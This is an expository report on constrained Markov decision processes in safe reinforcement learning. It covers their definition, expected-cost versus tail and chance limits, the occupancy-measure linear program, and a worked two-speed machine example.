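# Constrained Markov decision processes and their Lagrangian relaxation

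## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and must earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, its cost, within a fixed limit. For example, the reward might be a communication network's revenue and the cost the number of calls it drops. The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a reward but no cost limit, and which researchers in operations research, electrical engineering and computer science have used since the 1950s. CMDPs matter today mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues describe them as the prevalent way to formulate safety requirements in that field in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained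 MDPs* (2026).

### The ordinary Markov decision process

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg and Shwartz describe a Markov decision process with a set S of states and a set A of actions, some of which may be unavailable in some states. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent observes the state s and picks an action a. It then collects a reward r(s,a), and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these transition probabilities depend on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

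A network operator must decide which calls to accept. The state is the list of calls in progress and the type of the incoming call. The actions are to accept or refuse that call. The transition probabilities describe how calls arrive and end, and the reward is the fee for each call accepted. Every action affects both the money earned now and the states that come later, and these effects can conflict. For example, accepting a low-fee call earns money immediately but may leave no room for a high-fee call a minute later.

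The agent also needs a starting point and a way to add up rewards over time. A starting distribution μ gives the probability of each state at step 0. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets the weight of later rewards: a reward at step t counts γ^t times its face value. If no single reward exceeds R in size, the whole infinite sum cannot exceed R/(1−γ), so it is always finite. Because the start, the transitions and possibly the actions are random, the sum differs from run to run, and the quantity to maximise is its average, the expected discounted reward:

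J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here π stands for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

Rewards can also be averaged over the long run instead of discounted. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, preferred the average reward per step for computers and communication systems, which process so many jobs so quickly that discounting over their useful life is negligible. Much of the early theory of constrained problems uses this average. Most work on reinforcement learning uses the discounted version, which is easier to analyse.

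A history-dependent policy may use all earlier states and actions, the current state and the time. A stationary policy uses only the current state and applies the same rule at every step. Either kind may randomise, which means that it assigns a probability to each action and the agent draws one. For a stationary policy, π(a|s) denotes the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

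Feinberg and Shwartz warn that the field has no standard terminology for policies, and no agreement on whether "stationary" policies include randomised ones. In their chapter, "stationary" on its own excludes randomised policies. This report follows the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, which includes them.

With finitely many states and actions, the ordinary problem has a deterministic policy that, from every starting state, is at least as good as any other policy, including those that randomise or remember the whole past. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post on how the two models relate, calls such a policy "uniformly optimal".

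The reason lies in an equation. Let V(s) be the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from state s. These values satisfy the optimality equation

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The bracket is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that picks, in each state, an action with the largest bracket follows a deterministic policy and earns V(s) from every s. Memory cannot improve on this, since the past enters the bracket only through the current state. Nor can randomising, because an average of several brackets never exceeds the largest of them. The starting distribution does not appear in the equation at all, which is why one policy serves every start.

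### Adding a cost and a budget

All of that depends on having a single quantity to maximise. Dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve the optimality equation step by step, usually cannot directly handle one objective under limits on others. Feinberg and Shwartz write that until about the early 1980s most research in the field dealt with optimality equations and ways to solve them, and that much of it then moved to problems the equations do not cover, many of them with several criteria.

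A CMDP adds two items to the ordinary model: a cost c(s,a) for each state and action, and a budget d. Costs accumulate exactly as rewards do, which gives an expected discounted cost:

J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The complete model is the tuple (S, A, P, r, c, d, μ, γ). Its items are these:

- S is the set of states. A state has to contain whatever matters for the next transition, reward and cost. It does not normally contain the amount of cost already spent in the current run.
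- A is the set of actions. The budget does not forbid any particular action; it limits how much all of them together may cost on average.
- P holds the transition probabilities. Nothing happens to the system when a run's total cost passes d, and the run simply continues.
- r is the reward, the quantity to make large.
- c is the cost, the quantity to limit. It may measure the use of a resource such as energy. It may also be an indicator that equals 1 whenever the system is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and J_c(π) is then the expected discounted number of steps spent in unsafe states.
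- d is the upper limit on J_c(π). It is a limit on a discounted total and not on a single step. A cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so the same d can be lax under one discount factor and severe under another.
- μ is the starting distribution. In the ordinary model it hardly matters, because one policy is best from everywhere. Here it helps to determine which policies stay within the budget.
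- γ is the discount factor, normally the same for reward and cost.

Authors differ in how much of this they put into the tuple. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, include both the starting distribution and the limits. Kushwaha and colleagues leave both out of the tuple and bring them in afterwards. The problem is the same either way:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

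A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, and optimal if it is feasible and earns at least as much as every other feasible policy. Policies may depend on history and may randomise. In the ordinary model, which has no limit, some deterministic policy is optimal even among all of these. With a limit, an optimal policy may have to randomise, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, under broad conditions, some stationary policy is still optimal.

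If the policy that maximises reward alone has a cost of at most d, the budget has no effect and that policy is still optimal. If d is too low, no policy meets the budget. With one cost, we can check for this by solving the ordinary MDP with reward −c and comparing the cost of its optimal policy with d. The interesting case lies between these two, where some policy meets the budget but the one that maximises reward exceeds it.

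A constrained MDP can also have m cost functions c₁, …, c_m with budgets d₁, …, d_m, and a feasible policy must then satisfy J_{c_i}(π) ≤ d_i for every i. Such a policy may not exist even if each budget can be met separately. For example, a robot may be able to save battery or keep its distance from people, but not both. Sharing a discount factor across the constraints also matters. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's 2000 theorem that deciding whether any feasible policy exists is NP-hard when the constraints have distinct discount factors, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

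### Costs to keep low and utilities to keep high

Much of the literature instead states the constraint as a lower bound. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Feinberg and Shwartz, and Lu and colleagues all use a second reward, often called a utility, whose expected discounted sum must be at least some threshold b. Lu and colleagues give the example of a wireless network whose controller maximises throughput, the amount of data carried, while keeping average connectivity above a target rate.

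The two conventions describe the same problems. Let u be the utility and J_u(π) its expected discounted sum. Setting c = −u and d = −b turns J_u(π) ≥ b into J_c(π) ≤ d. Some theorems and programs require nonnegative costs. If u always lies between 0 and 1, setting c = 1 − u and d = 1/(1−γ) − b gives an equivalent constraint with nonnegative costs. For example, let u equal 1 at each step when a device is connected and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The largest possible discounted sum is then 10, so requiring a discounted connected time of at least 9 is the same as requiring a discounted disconnected time of at most 1.

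The notation is easy to misread because it varies between papers. In the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, c is a quantity to keep small, but in the paper by Lu and colleagues it is a constraint reward, which should be kept large. The sign in front of the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constrained quantity, changes with the convention. Control engineers often minimise one cost subject to limits on others instead of maximising a reward, which is equivalent to setting the reward to minus the first cost.

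### Where the model came from

Feinberg and Shwartz trace the ordinary model to the 1940s and early 1950s, when Abraham Wald and others applied step-by-step optimisation to statistical testing, and Kenneth Arrow and others applied it to inventory control. Richard Bellman studied dynamic programming systematically. Many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's paper on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs, since a stochastic game with one player is an MDP.

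Kushwaha and colleagues credit the CMDP to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, but the problem is much older. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often the system visits each state and takes each action. Beutler and Ross (1985) maximised average reward under a hard limit on average cost. They had in mind computer and communication systems, where an operator might want an absolute limit on how often the system crashes or on the throughput of some part of it.

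Communication networks showed the need for constraints. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes how telephony, data and cable television had long run on separate networks, each built for one service. In a telephone network, all calls needed the same resources and the same quality. Once voice, video and data shared a network, each kind of traffic had its own bounds on delay, the share of data lost and throughput. With a technology called Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), a user could make a contract with the network that guaranteed such bounds for a whole session, provided the user's traffic kept to agreed limits.

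An operator in that position has to maximise one quantity while meeting several guarantees. Brown, Tong and Singh applied reinforcement learning to a case in which a network operator earns revenue for each call it accepts. The operator must choose calls to maximise revenue while meeting its guarantees to customers already connected. Subtracting a penalty from the revenue for each broken guarantee would require putting a sum of money on the breach, and the contract specifies only a bound.

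### A limit or a penalty

The standard alternative to a CMDP is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight, subtract it from the reward, and solve an ordinary MDP. This is simple, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is not negotiable. Their main practical objection is that a weight sets the trade-off between two quantities but not the level that either will reach. To get a particular level, one has to guess a weight, train, check the result and guess again. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to equal zero, and finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs.

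They add that a stated limit improves accountability, because it is either met or not, and anyone who relaxes it has visibly changed the problem. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

A weight that works in one place may also fail in another. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) simulated the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, using a controller that plans with a model of each room. They required room temperatures to stay within a comfort band, once as a limit and once through a penalty for leaving the band, and kept everything else the same. On the 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight scored 0.2% better than the limit. On 48 new buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix's climate, because the energy and carbon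 needed for comfort differ between buildings and climates. A weight ten times as large matched the limit on both sets. The larger weight works because the penalty applies only to temperatures outside the band. Where the penalty applies to every unit of cost, as in the weighted sums that Ramirez and colleagues criticise, too large a weight pushes the cost far below the limit and reduces reward unnecessarily.

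The building study is not quite a test of CMDPs, because its limit applied to every predicted step and a CMDP limits only an expected sum. It is still relevant to the choice between a limit and a penalty, and it shows when a penalty is better. The official score gave comfort a weight of 0.6. When Chen and colleagues re-scored the same runs with a comfort weight below about 0.15, the penalty did better, by as much as 28% at the lowest weight they tried, because full comfort was then not worth what had to be given up for it. Ramirez and colleagues likewise accept penalties for soft preferences. A limit suits a numerical requirement set from outside, such as a contract or a safety threshold. If one instead knows how much weight each unit of cost should have, an ordinary MDP with that penalty built in is already the right problem.

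### The two-speed machine

A machine with two speeds is about the smallest CMDP in which the budget makes a difference. It has two states, Working and Down, and starts in Working. The discount factor is γ = 1/2 and the budget is d = 0.8. The table below lists the remaining items.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Slow | 1 | 0 | Working |
| Working | Fast | 2 | 1 | Working or Down, with probability 1/2 each |
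| Down | (only one) | 0 | 0 | Working |

Running fast earns twice as much as running slow, but it causes wear, which is the cost, and half the time it leaves the machine unable to run in the next step. There are exactly two deterministic policies, because Working is the only state with a choice of actions.

The policy "always slow" keeps the machine in Working forever. Its expected discounted reward is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and its cost is 0.

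For always fast, let W be the expected discounted reward from Working and D the same from Down. A machine that is Down earns nothing for one step and then returns to Working, so D = W/2. From Working it earns 2 and then continues, at half weight, from either state with equal probability:

W = 2 + ½(½W + ½D) = 2 + ¼W + ⅛W = 2 + ⅜W

Hence ⅝W = 2 and W = 3.2. The cost of each fast step is half its reward, and all other steps have zero cost and reward, so the expected discounted cost is 1.6. Summing the rewards from the first four steps gives a partial check on W. The machine is in Working with probability 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8 at those steps, so they contribute 2 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.156, or about 3.03 of the 3.2.

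With V(Working) = 3.2 and V(Down) = 1.6, the bracket in the optimality equation for Working is 1 + ½ × 3.2 = 2.6 for slow and 3.2 for fast. Without the budget, always choosing fast is therefore the best of all policies from both Working and Down.

Always fast is infeasible from Working because its cost is 1.6 and the budget is 0.8. If the machine started in Down instead, the same policy would have a cost of exactly 0.8 and be feasible. Always slow, the only other deterministic policy, uses none of the budget from Working. We have not yet determined the best way to use the budget.

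## What does a limit on expected discounted cost guarantee?

The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d limits the average discounted total cost over the runs that the policy π can produce. Low-cost steps can offset a high-cost step, and low-cost runs can offset high-cost runs, so the constraint does not limit the cost of any single step or run.

In the two-speed machine example, a policy can be feasible even though half of its runs exceed the budget. Suppose the operator tosses a coin once, before the run starts, and then follows the always-slow policy after heads and the always-fast policy after tails. The two policies have expected costs of 0 and 1.6, so the average is 0.8, which is exactly the budget. A run after heads costs 0. After tails, the cheapest possible run is one in which the machine breaks down after every fast step, and it costs 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. A run without any breakdown costs 2.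 Every run after tails therefore exceeds the budget by at least two thirds, and the operator knows this as soon as the coin lands.

Random transitions and starting states can have the same effect as the coin. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to balance a double pendulum under a limit on average cost. The controllers learned to prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested a simulated car that had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25 per episode. A standard Lagrangian method had an average cost of 19.2, but 29.2% of its episodes exceeded 25, and the average cost of those episodes was 48.1.

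If costs are never negative, the limit guarantees that at most a quarter of runs cost 4d or more, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above d. In general, at most 1/k of runs can cost kd or more (Markov's inequality). This is a weak guarantee. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, count any episode that costs more than 4d as a catastrophe, and a policy can meet the expected limit even if almost a quarter of its episodes are catastrophes. The inequality also gives no useful bound on how many runs slightly exceed d. For example, 99% of runs could cost 1.01d if the other 1% cost nothing.

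As *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out, a limit of zero on expected cost ensures that a policy never enters an unsafe state, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, apart from cases with probability zero. Most earlier work used positive limits, such as 25, which don't ensure this.

### Discounted and undiscounted budgets

Discounting makes early costs count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 adds only 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, to the total. Suppose a 1,000-step episode has 25 unit costs. Their discounted total is about 2.5 if they are spread evenly, 22 if they all fall in the first 25 steps, and 0.001 if they all fall in the last 25.

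Discounting later costs makes sense if the run may stop at any time. J_c(π) equals the expected undiscounted cost of a run that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, which for γ = 0.99 means a run of 100 steps on average. Discounting makes less sense if the system will certainly run for 1,000 steps and a crash near the end does as much harm as one near the start. Suppose that γ = 0.99, a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the limit d is 0.01. A policy that is certain to crash at step 459 satisfies this limit, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01, so the limit does not keep the probability of a crash below one percent.

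The theory limits discounted cost, but many tasks limit the undiscounted cost of an episode, as Lim and Yoo (2026) note in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. They add that the limit and the cost must be on the same scale. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the constraint on discounted cost but train simulated robots with limits as high as 400. The robots incur a cost of 1 at each step on which they move too fast. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of these costs cannot exceed 100, so a limit of 400 can constrain only an undiscounted total.

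Some algorithms mix discounted and undiscounted costs. In the vision–language study, Tetteh and Fleming set γ = 0.99 and d = 25, and adjust the Lagrange multiplier by comparing d with the undiscounted cost of recent episodes. The policy learns from estimates of future cost, and Tetteh and Fleming (2026) observe in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the usual implementations train such estimates on discounted targets.

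This mismatch has three consequences:

- A budget does not carry over from one scale to the other. With γ = 0.99, a discounted budget of 25 allows a steady cost of 0.25 per step, which is 250 over 1,000 steps. The same number is ten times as strict when it limits the undiscounted total.
- Theorems about the discounted problem do not directly cover an algorithm that prices one quantity and reduces another. Such an algorithm can still work, because the policy does take account of a late hazard once it is near. But it gives little weight to costs several hundred steps ahead.
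- In an episode of fixed length without discounting, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. A stationary policy may then fall short of the optimum unless the state includes the time.

The measured episode costs are still valid evidence of what a policy did. They are not evidence that it solved the discounted problem.

### Other limits

Several other constraints control what the expected limit leaves open. In the table, C is the cost of one run, with or without discounting.

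| Limit | Formula | A case it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at every step | E[c(s_t,a_t)] ≤ d_t for every t | Many devices that draw on one power supply at the same time |
| Peak cost | max over t of c(s_t,a_t) ≤ d, with probability 1 | A machine that a single overload would destroy |
| Almost-sure limit on the total | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | A vehicle with one tank of fuel |
| Chance constraint | P(C > d) ≤ δ | A robot for which a small, stated risk of failure is acceptable |
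| Tail average | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | An investor for whom the size of rare losses matters |

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a per-step limit that holds on average from one that holds with certainty. The second kind suits planetary exploration and medical treatment, where even the learning phase must be safe. Its threshold can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. If the threshold is constant, this kind of limit is equivalent to a limit on the peak cost in every run.

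Neither a per-step limit nor a cumulative one can replace the other. In the two-speed machine, a per-step limit of 0.8 rules out fast altogether, and a limit of 1 allows it always. No per-step limit can ration it. A cumulative limit can, but it cannot prevent a short spike in cost. For Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, such a spike is the main concern, since one large violation can be catastrophic however small the total is. They show that a limit on the peak can leave a duality gap, which makes Lagrangian methods less reliable. Because the exact peak is hard to predict, their method uses a value V that satisfies

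V(s) = (1 − γ) c(s) + γ max{ c(s), E[V(s′)] }

where the cost depends only on the state. With deterministic transitions, they treat a limit on V as equivalent to a limit on the peak. With random ones, the formula averages over next states, so a rare spike can again go unnoticed.

A chance constraint allows a stated share of bad runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the version that suits collision avoidance: the robot must stay in a safe set throughout the episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They note that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply this condition but is not equivalent to it. The link is an inequality that Wachi and colleagues give:

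P(the run ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ E[number of steps in unsafe states]

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below δ is therefore enough to keep the probability of entering an unsafe state below δ, but it can be much too strict. Suppose 1% of runs enter an unsafe state and stay there for 50 steps. The probability is 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. The two are equal if the unsafe event can happen only once, as with a crash that ends the run, and a limit on expected undiscounted cost is then a chance constraint.

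A chance constraint ignores the size of an overspend: a run that exceeds the budget by 1 counts the same as one that exceeds it by 1,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes size into account. CVaR_α(C) is the average cost of the worst share α of runs, and a standard formula for it is

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of ( ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α )

The best ν is the cost that separates the worst share α of runs from the rest. Some papers, including the one by Sootla and colleagues, use α for the share outside the tail, so their formula divides by 1 − α. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. For the coin toss in the two-speed machine, the worst half of runs follow the always-fast policy, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1.6.

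CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0, so limits on CVaR range from a limit on expected cost to an almost-sure limit. If CVaR_α(C) is at most d, then less than a share α of runs exceed d, because otherwise the average cost of the worst share α would be above d.

The cost of the worst episodes can be far above the mean. In a simulated task called PointPush1, a method that Tetteh and Fleming built to control the tail of the cost distribution had a mean cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes had a mean cost of 204. Reporting only the overall mean would have made this policy look safe.

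A tail average can also apply to single steps. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) averages over the worst steps, weighted by discounting, instead of the worst runs. This is easier to solve because, once ν is fixed, the problem is an ordinary CMDP in which ν + max(c − ν, 0)/α replaces the cost c. But it controls spikes in cost rather than a run's total. A run with a moderate cost at every step can have a very high total and no unusually bad steps.

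### Adding the remaining budget to the state

To keep every run within budget, an agent generally has to know how much it has already spent. The ordinary state does not contain this information. Sootla and colleagues add it as an extra variable z, which starts at d and changes after each step:

z′ = (z − c(s,a)) / γ

Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget to the next step, where a unit of cost adds less to the original discounted total. Costs are non-negative, so once z falls below 0, the run has exceeded its budget and cannot recover. From then on, a large penalty replaces the usual reward. The result is an ordinary MDP on the pairs (s, z), which standard algorithms can solve. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy still has a finite expected penalty, that policy is also optimal under the almost-sure limit.

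In the two-speed machine, z starts at 0.8. Running fast costs 1, which is too much, so the machine must run slow at step 0. Then z = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and it can run fast at step 1, which leaves z = (1.6 − 1)/0.5 = 1.2. What happens next depends on luck:

- If the machine is still working, it can run fast at step 2. This leaves z = 0.4, so at step 3 it must run slow if it is working.
- If it is down, step 2 costs nothing and z rises to 2.4. No run can cost more than 2 from then on, so the machine can run fast for good.

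The machine can be in the state Working at step 3 in both cases, but the best action differs between them. A policy that depends only on the current state must treat both cases the same way.

The best policy is to run fast whenever the machine is working and z is at least 1. Solving the optimality equation on the pairs (s, z) gives an expected reward of about 2.56 and an expected cost of about 0.75. The coin toss gives an expected reward of 2.6, the mean of 2 and 3.2, so keeping every run within budget reduces the expected reward by only about 1.5% in this example.

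In practice, the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee becomes approximate. The extra variable also adds one dimension to the state space for each constraint, and the agent can still exceed the cost limit while it is learning. In the 2022 experiments of Sootla and colleagues, all test runs of a swinging pendulum stayed within the limit, but a few runs in a more complex navigation task did not.

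Later results are mixed. Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings of this approach on a navigation task with many hazards. None brought the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within budget, and reward collapsed as the penalties grew. Moghimi and Ávila Pires had more success in the car task. Their agent observed its accumulated cost, and its multiplier penalized only cost above the budget. When trained for a budget of 25, it exceeded the budget in 0.7% of episodes, compared with 29.2% for the standard method, but its reward was lower, at 30.1 compared with 36.7.

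They also found that the variable works better without discounting. The benchmark limits undiscounted cost, so an undiscounted variable tracks the right quantity. Repeated division by γ also magnifies early costs. With γ = 0.99, the effect of a cost at the first step on z grows about 150-fold over 500 steps, so the agent has to learn how to act over a very wide range of values. Sootla and colleagues likewise set the discount factor for safety costs to 1 in all their experiments with the method.

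### When is an expected limit the right choice?

The main argument for limiting expected cost is that expected cost is linear. The expected cost of a run is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, and the expected cost of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their expected costs. Expected future cost depends only on the current state and the policy followed from there, not on the cost already incurred. Because costs add across steps, subtracting a weighted cost from the reward leaves an ordinary MDP. The probability that C exceeds d also averages over a coin toss between two policies, but it is not a sum of separate amounts for each step, because whether one more unit of cost takes C above d depends on the cost already incurred.

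Optimal policies are much easier to compute under expected limits than under chance or almost-sure limits. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that linear programming finds an optimal policy under expected limits in polynomial time if the policy may randomise. For chance and almost-sure limits, the problem is NP-hard even with randomised policies. When a small excess is acceptable, McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints. Its policy achieves at least the optimal reward and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen small amount. For a chance constraint, both the budget and the permitted probability of exceeding it may have to rise slightly.

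A limit on expected cost is also often what the application needs. A company that pays the energy bill for thousands of similar runs cares about their average cost, so a high bill for one run does no harm if others are low. Similarly, a network operator whose contract limits the long-run share of dropped calls can tolerate a bad period if others are good.

A limit on expected discounted cost is hardest to justify when harm is rare and irreversible. An accident that costs 1,000 and happens in one run in 1,000 adds as much to the undiscounted average as a scratch that costs 1 in every run. A policy can therefore cause more accidents and stay within the limit by causing fewer scratches. One remedy is a separate constraint on accidents, with a cost of 1 per accident and a budget equal to the acceptable probability of an accident. If an accident ends the run and the cost is undiscounted, this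 constraint limits exactly that probability and stays linear. It does not help when small costs accumulate and only an extreme total is dangerous, as with a patient's exposure to radiation. That case needs a limit on the total cost in each run or on the tail of its distribution.

Changing the constraint does not make rare harm easier to measure. If an accident happens in one run in 10,000, a test of 100 runs will show none about 99% of the time. In those tests, neither the measured mean nor the average of the ten worst runs reflects the accident.

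## How does an optimal policy behave, and why may it have to randomise?

A policy's expected reward and cost depend only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy that uses only the current state therefore has the same expected reward and cost as one that uses the whole past, if their frequencies match. Solving a CMDP then becomes a linear program, which maximises a linear function of these frequencies subject to linear equations and inequalities.

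### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy gives each state s and action a the share

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. The sum is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. If a run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, then x(s,a) is the probability that its last step consists of taking action a in state s.

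In the two-speed machine, each fast step costs 1, so the always-fast policy's expected cost of 1.6 is also its expected discounted number of fast steps. Multiplying by 1 − γ = 1/2 gives fast a share of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for Down. Under the always-slow policy, slow has a share of 1.

Every visit to the pair (s,a) earns r(s,a) and costs c(s,a). The totals are therefore

J_r(π) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ)

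J_c(π) = Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) / (1 − γ)

The objective and the constraints are both linear in the occupancy measure x. A mixture policy draws one policy from a list before the run starts, so its occupancy measure is the average of the listed policies' occupancy measures, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy.

Not every set of shares is possible. The machine cannot run fast all the time, for example, because running fast sometimes leaves it Down. To find the possible shares, take any policy, with or without memory. The probability of being in state s′ at step t + 1 is the sum, over all states s and actions a, of Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) P(s′|s,a). Multiplying by (1 − γ)γ^(t+1), adding up over all t and including the starting step gives

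Σ x(s′,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

The left-hand side sums over the actions in s′ and gives the share of time spent there. The right-hand side accounts for the ways of getting to s′, by starting in it or by moving there from some state. Each state has one such flow equation.

### Why memory does not help

Suppose that a policy π has occupancy measure x and uses its memory in some complicated way. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* constructs a stationary policy π′ with exactly the same occupancy measure. Write x(s) for the total share of state s, and let

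π′(a|s) = x(s,a) / x(s)

wherever x(s) is positive. In other states, π′ may do anything. Whenever π′ is in state s, it thus takes each action with the frequency that π has there over its whole course.

It remains to check that π′ spends the same share of time in each state. Let P′(s′|s) be the probability that π′ moves from s to s′ in one step. Since x(s,a) = x(s)π′(a|s), the flow equations for π become

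x(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s) P′(s′|s)

The state shares y(s) of π′ satisfy the same equations. Subtracting the two sets of equations shows that the difference e = x − y satisfies e(s′) = γ Σ e(s) P′(s′|s). Applying the transition probabilities P′ cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of e, so that sum is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the sum is zero. The two policies therefore have the same state shares. They also have the same x(s,a), because π′ divides each state's share among the actions in the same proportions.

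Conversely, by the same argument, any non-negative numbers x(s,a) that satisfy the flow equations are the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/x(s). The non-negative solutions of the flow equations are therefore exactly the achievable shares. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states the matching result for very general state spaces, including continuous ones, and credits the proof to Vivek Borkar's 1988 work.

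Stationary policies can achieve some trade-offs under discounting that they cannot achieve under long-run averages. Suppose an agent starts in a room and at each step can stay or leave for good. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to stay forever or leave immediately, its expected long-run share of time in the room is one half. No stationary policy can achieve this, because an agent that leaves with any positive probability at each step is certain to leave eventually, which makes its long-run share zero. With discounting, the steps before it leaves still count, so a suitable probability of leaving gives any share between those of leaving immediately and staying forever.

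### The linear program

The constrained problem is now to choose the numbers x(s,a) that

maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to the flow equation for every state, x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair, and

Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ) d

The factor 1 − γ on the right-hand side converts the budget from a discounted total to a share of time. Each additional cost adds another inequality of the same form. Dividing the solution x(s,a) by x(s) gives the probabilities of an optimal stationary policy. With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, the program has 10,000 unknowns and 1,000 flow equations, which ordinary software can handle. But the program requires the transition probabilities, and it becomes far too large in some problems, such as when each state is a camera image.

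Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, trace the method to work by De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne in the early 1960s on problems with finitely many states and actions. The linear program in those first papers came from the optimality equations rather than from occupancy measures. It has one unknown value per state and is the dual of the program above. Either form works for an unconstrained problem, but the version with occupancy measures is convenient for constraints because a limit on cost is another linear inequality.

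Derman devoted a chapter of his 1970 book to state-action frequencies and constraints, two years before his paper with Veinott. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, credit Borkar with the modern approach, which studies the set of all occupancy measures as a geometric object and also covers infinite state spaces. Research on learning still uses the program. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) takes it from Altman's 1999 book and derives its results from that formulation.

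### Solving the two-speed machine

The machine has three shares: x_S for running slow, x_F for running fast and x_D for being Down. It can only get to Down by running fast, which leads there half the time, so the flow equation for Down is

x_D = ½ × ½ x_F = ¼ x_F

The shares add up to 1, which gives x_S + 1.25 x_F = 1. (The flow equation for Working gives the same condition.) Fast is the only action with a cost, so the budget requires x_F ≤ ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. The quantity to maximise is x_S + 2x_F, or 1 + 0.75x_F after substituting for x_S. It rises with x_F, so the best choice is to run fast as much as the budget allows:

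x_S = 0.5, x_F = 0.4, x_D = 0.1

When the machine is working, it should therefore run fast with probability 0.4/(0.5 + 0.4) = 4/9. The expected discounted reward is (0.5 + 2 × 0.4)/(1 − ½) = 2.6, and the cost is 0.4/(1 − ½) = 0.8, which equals the budget.

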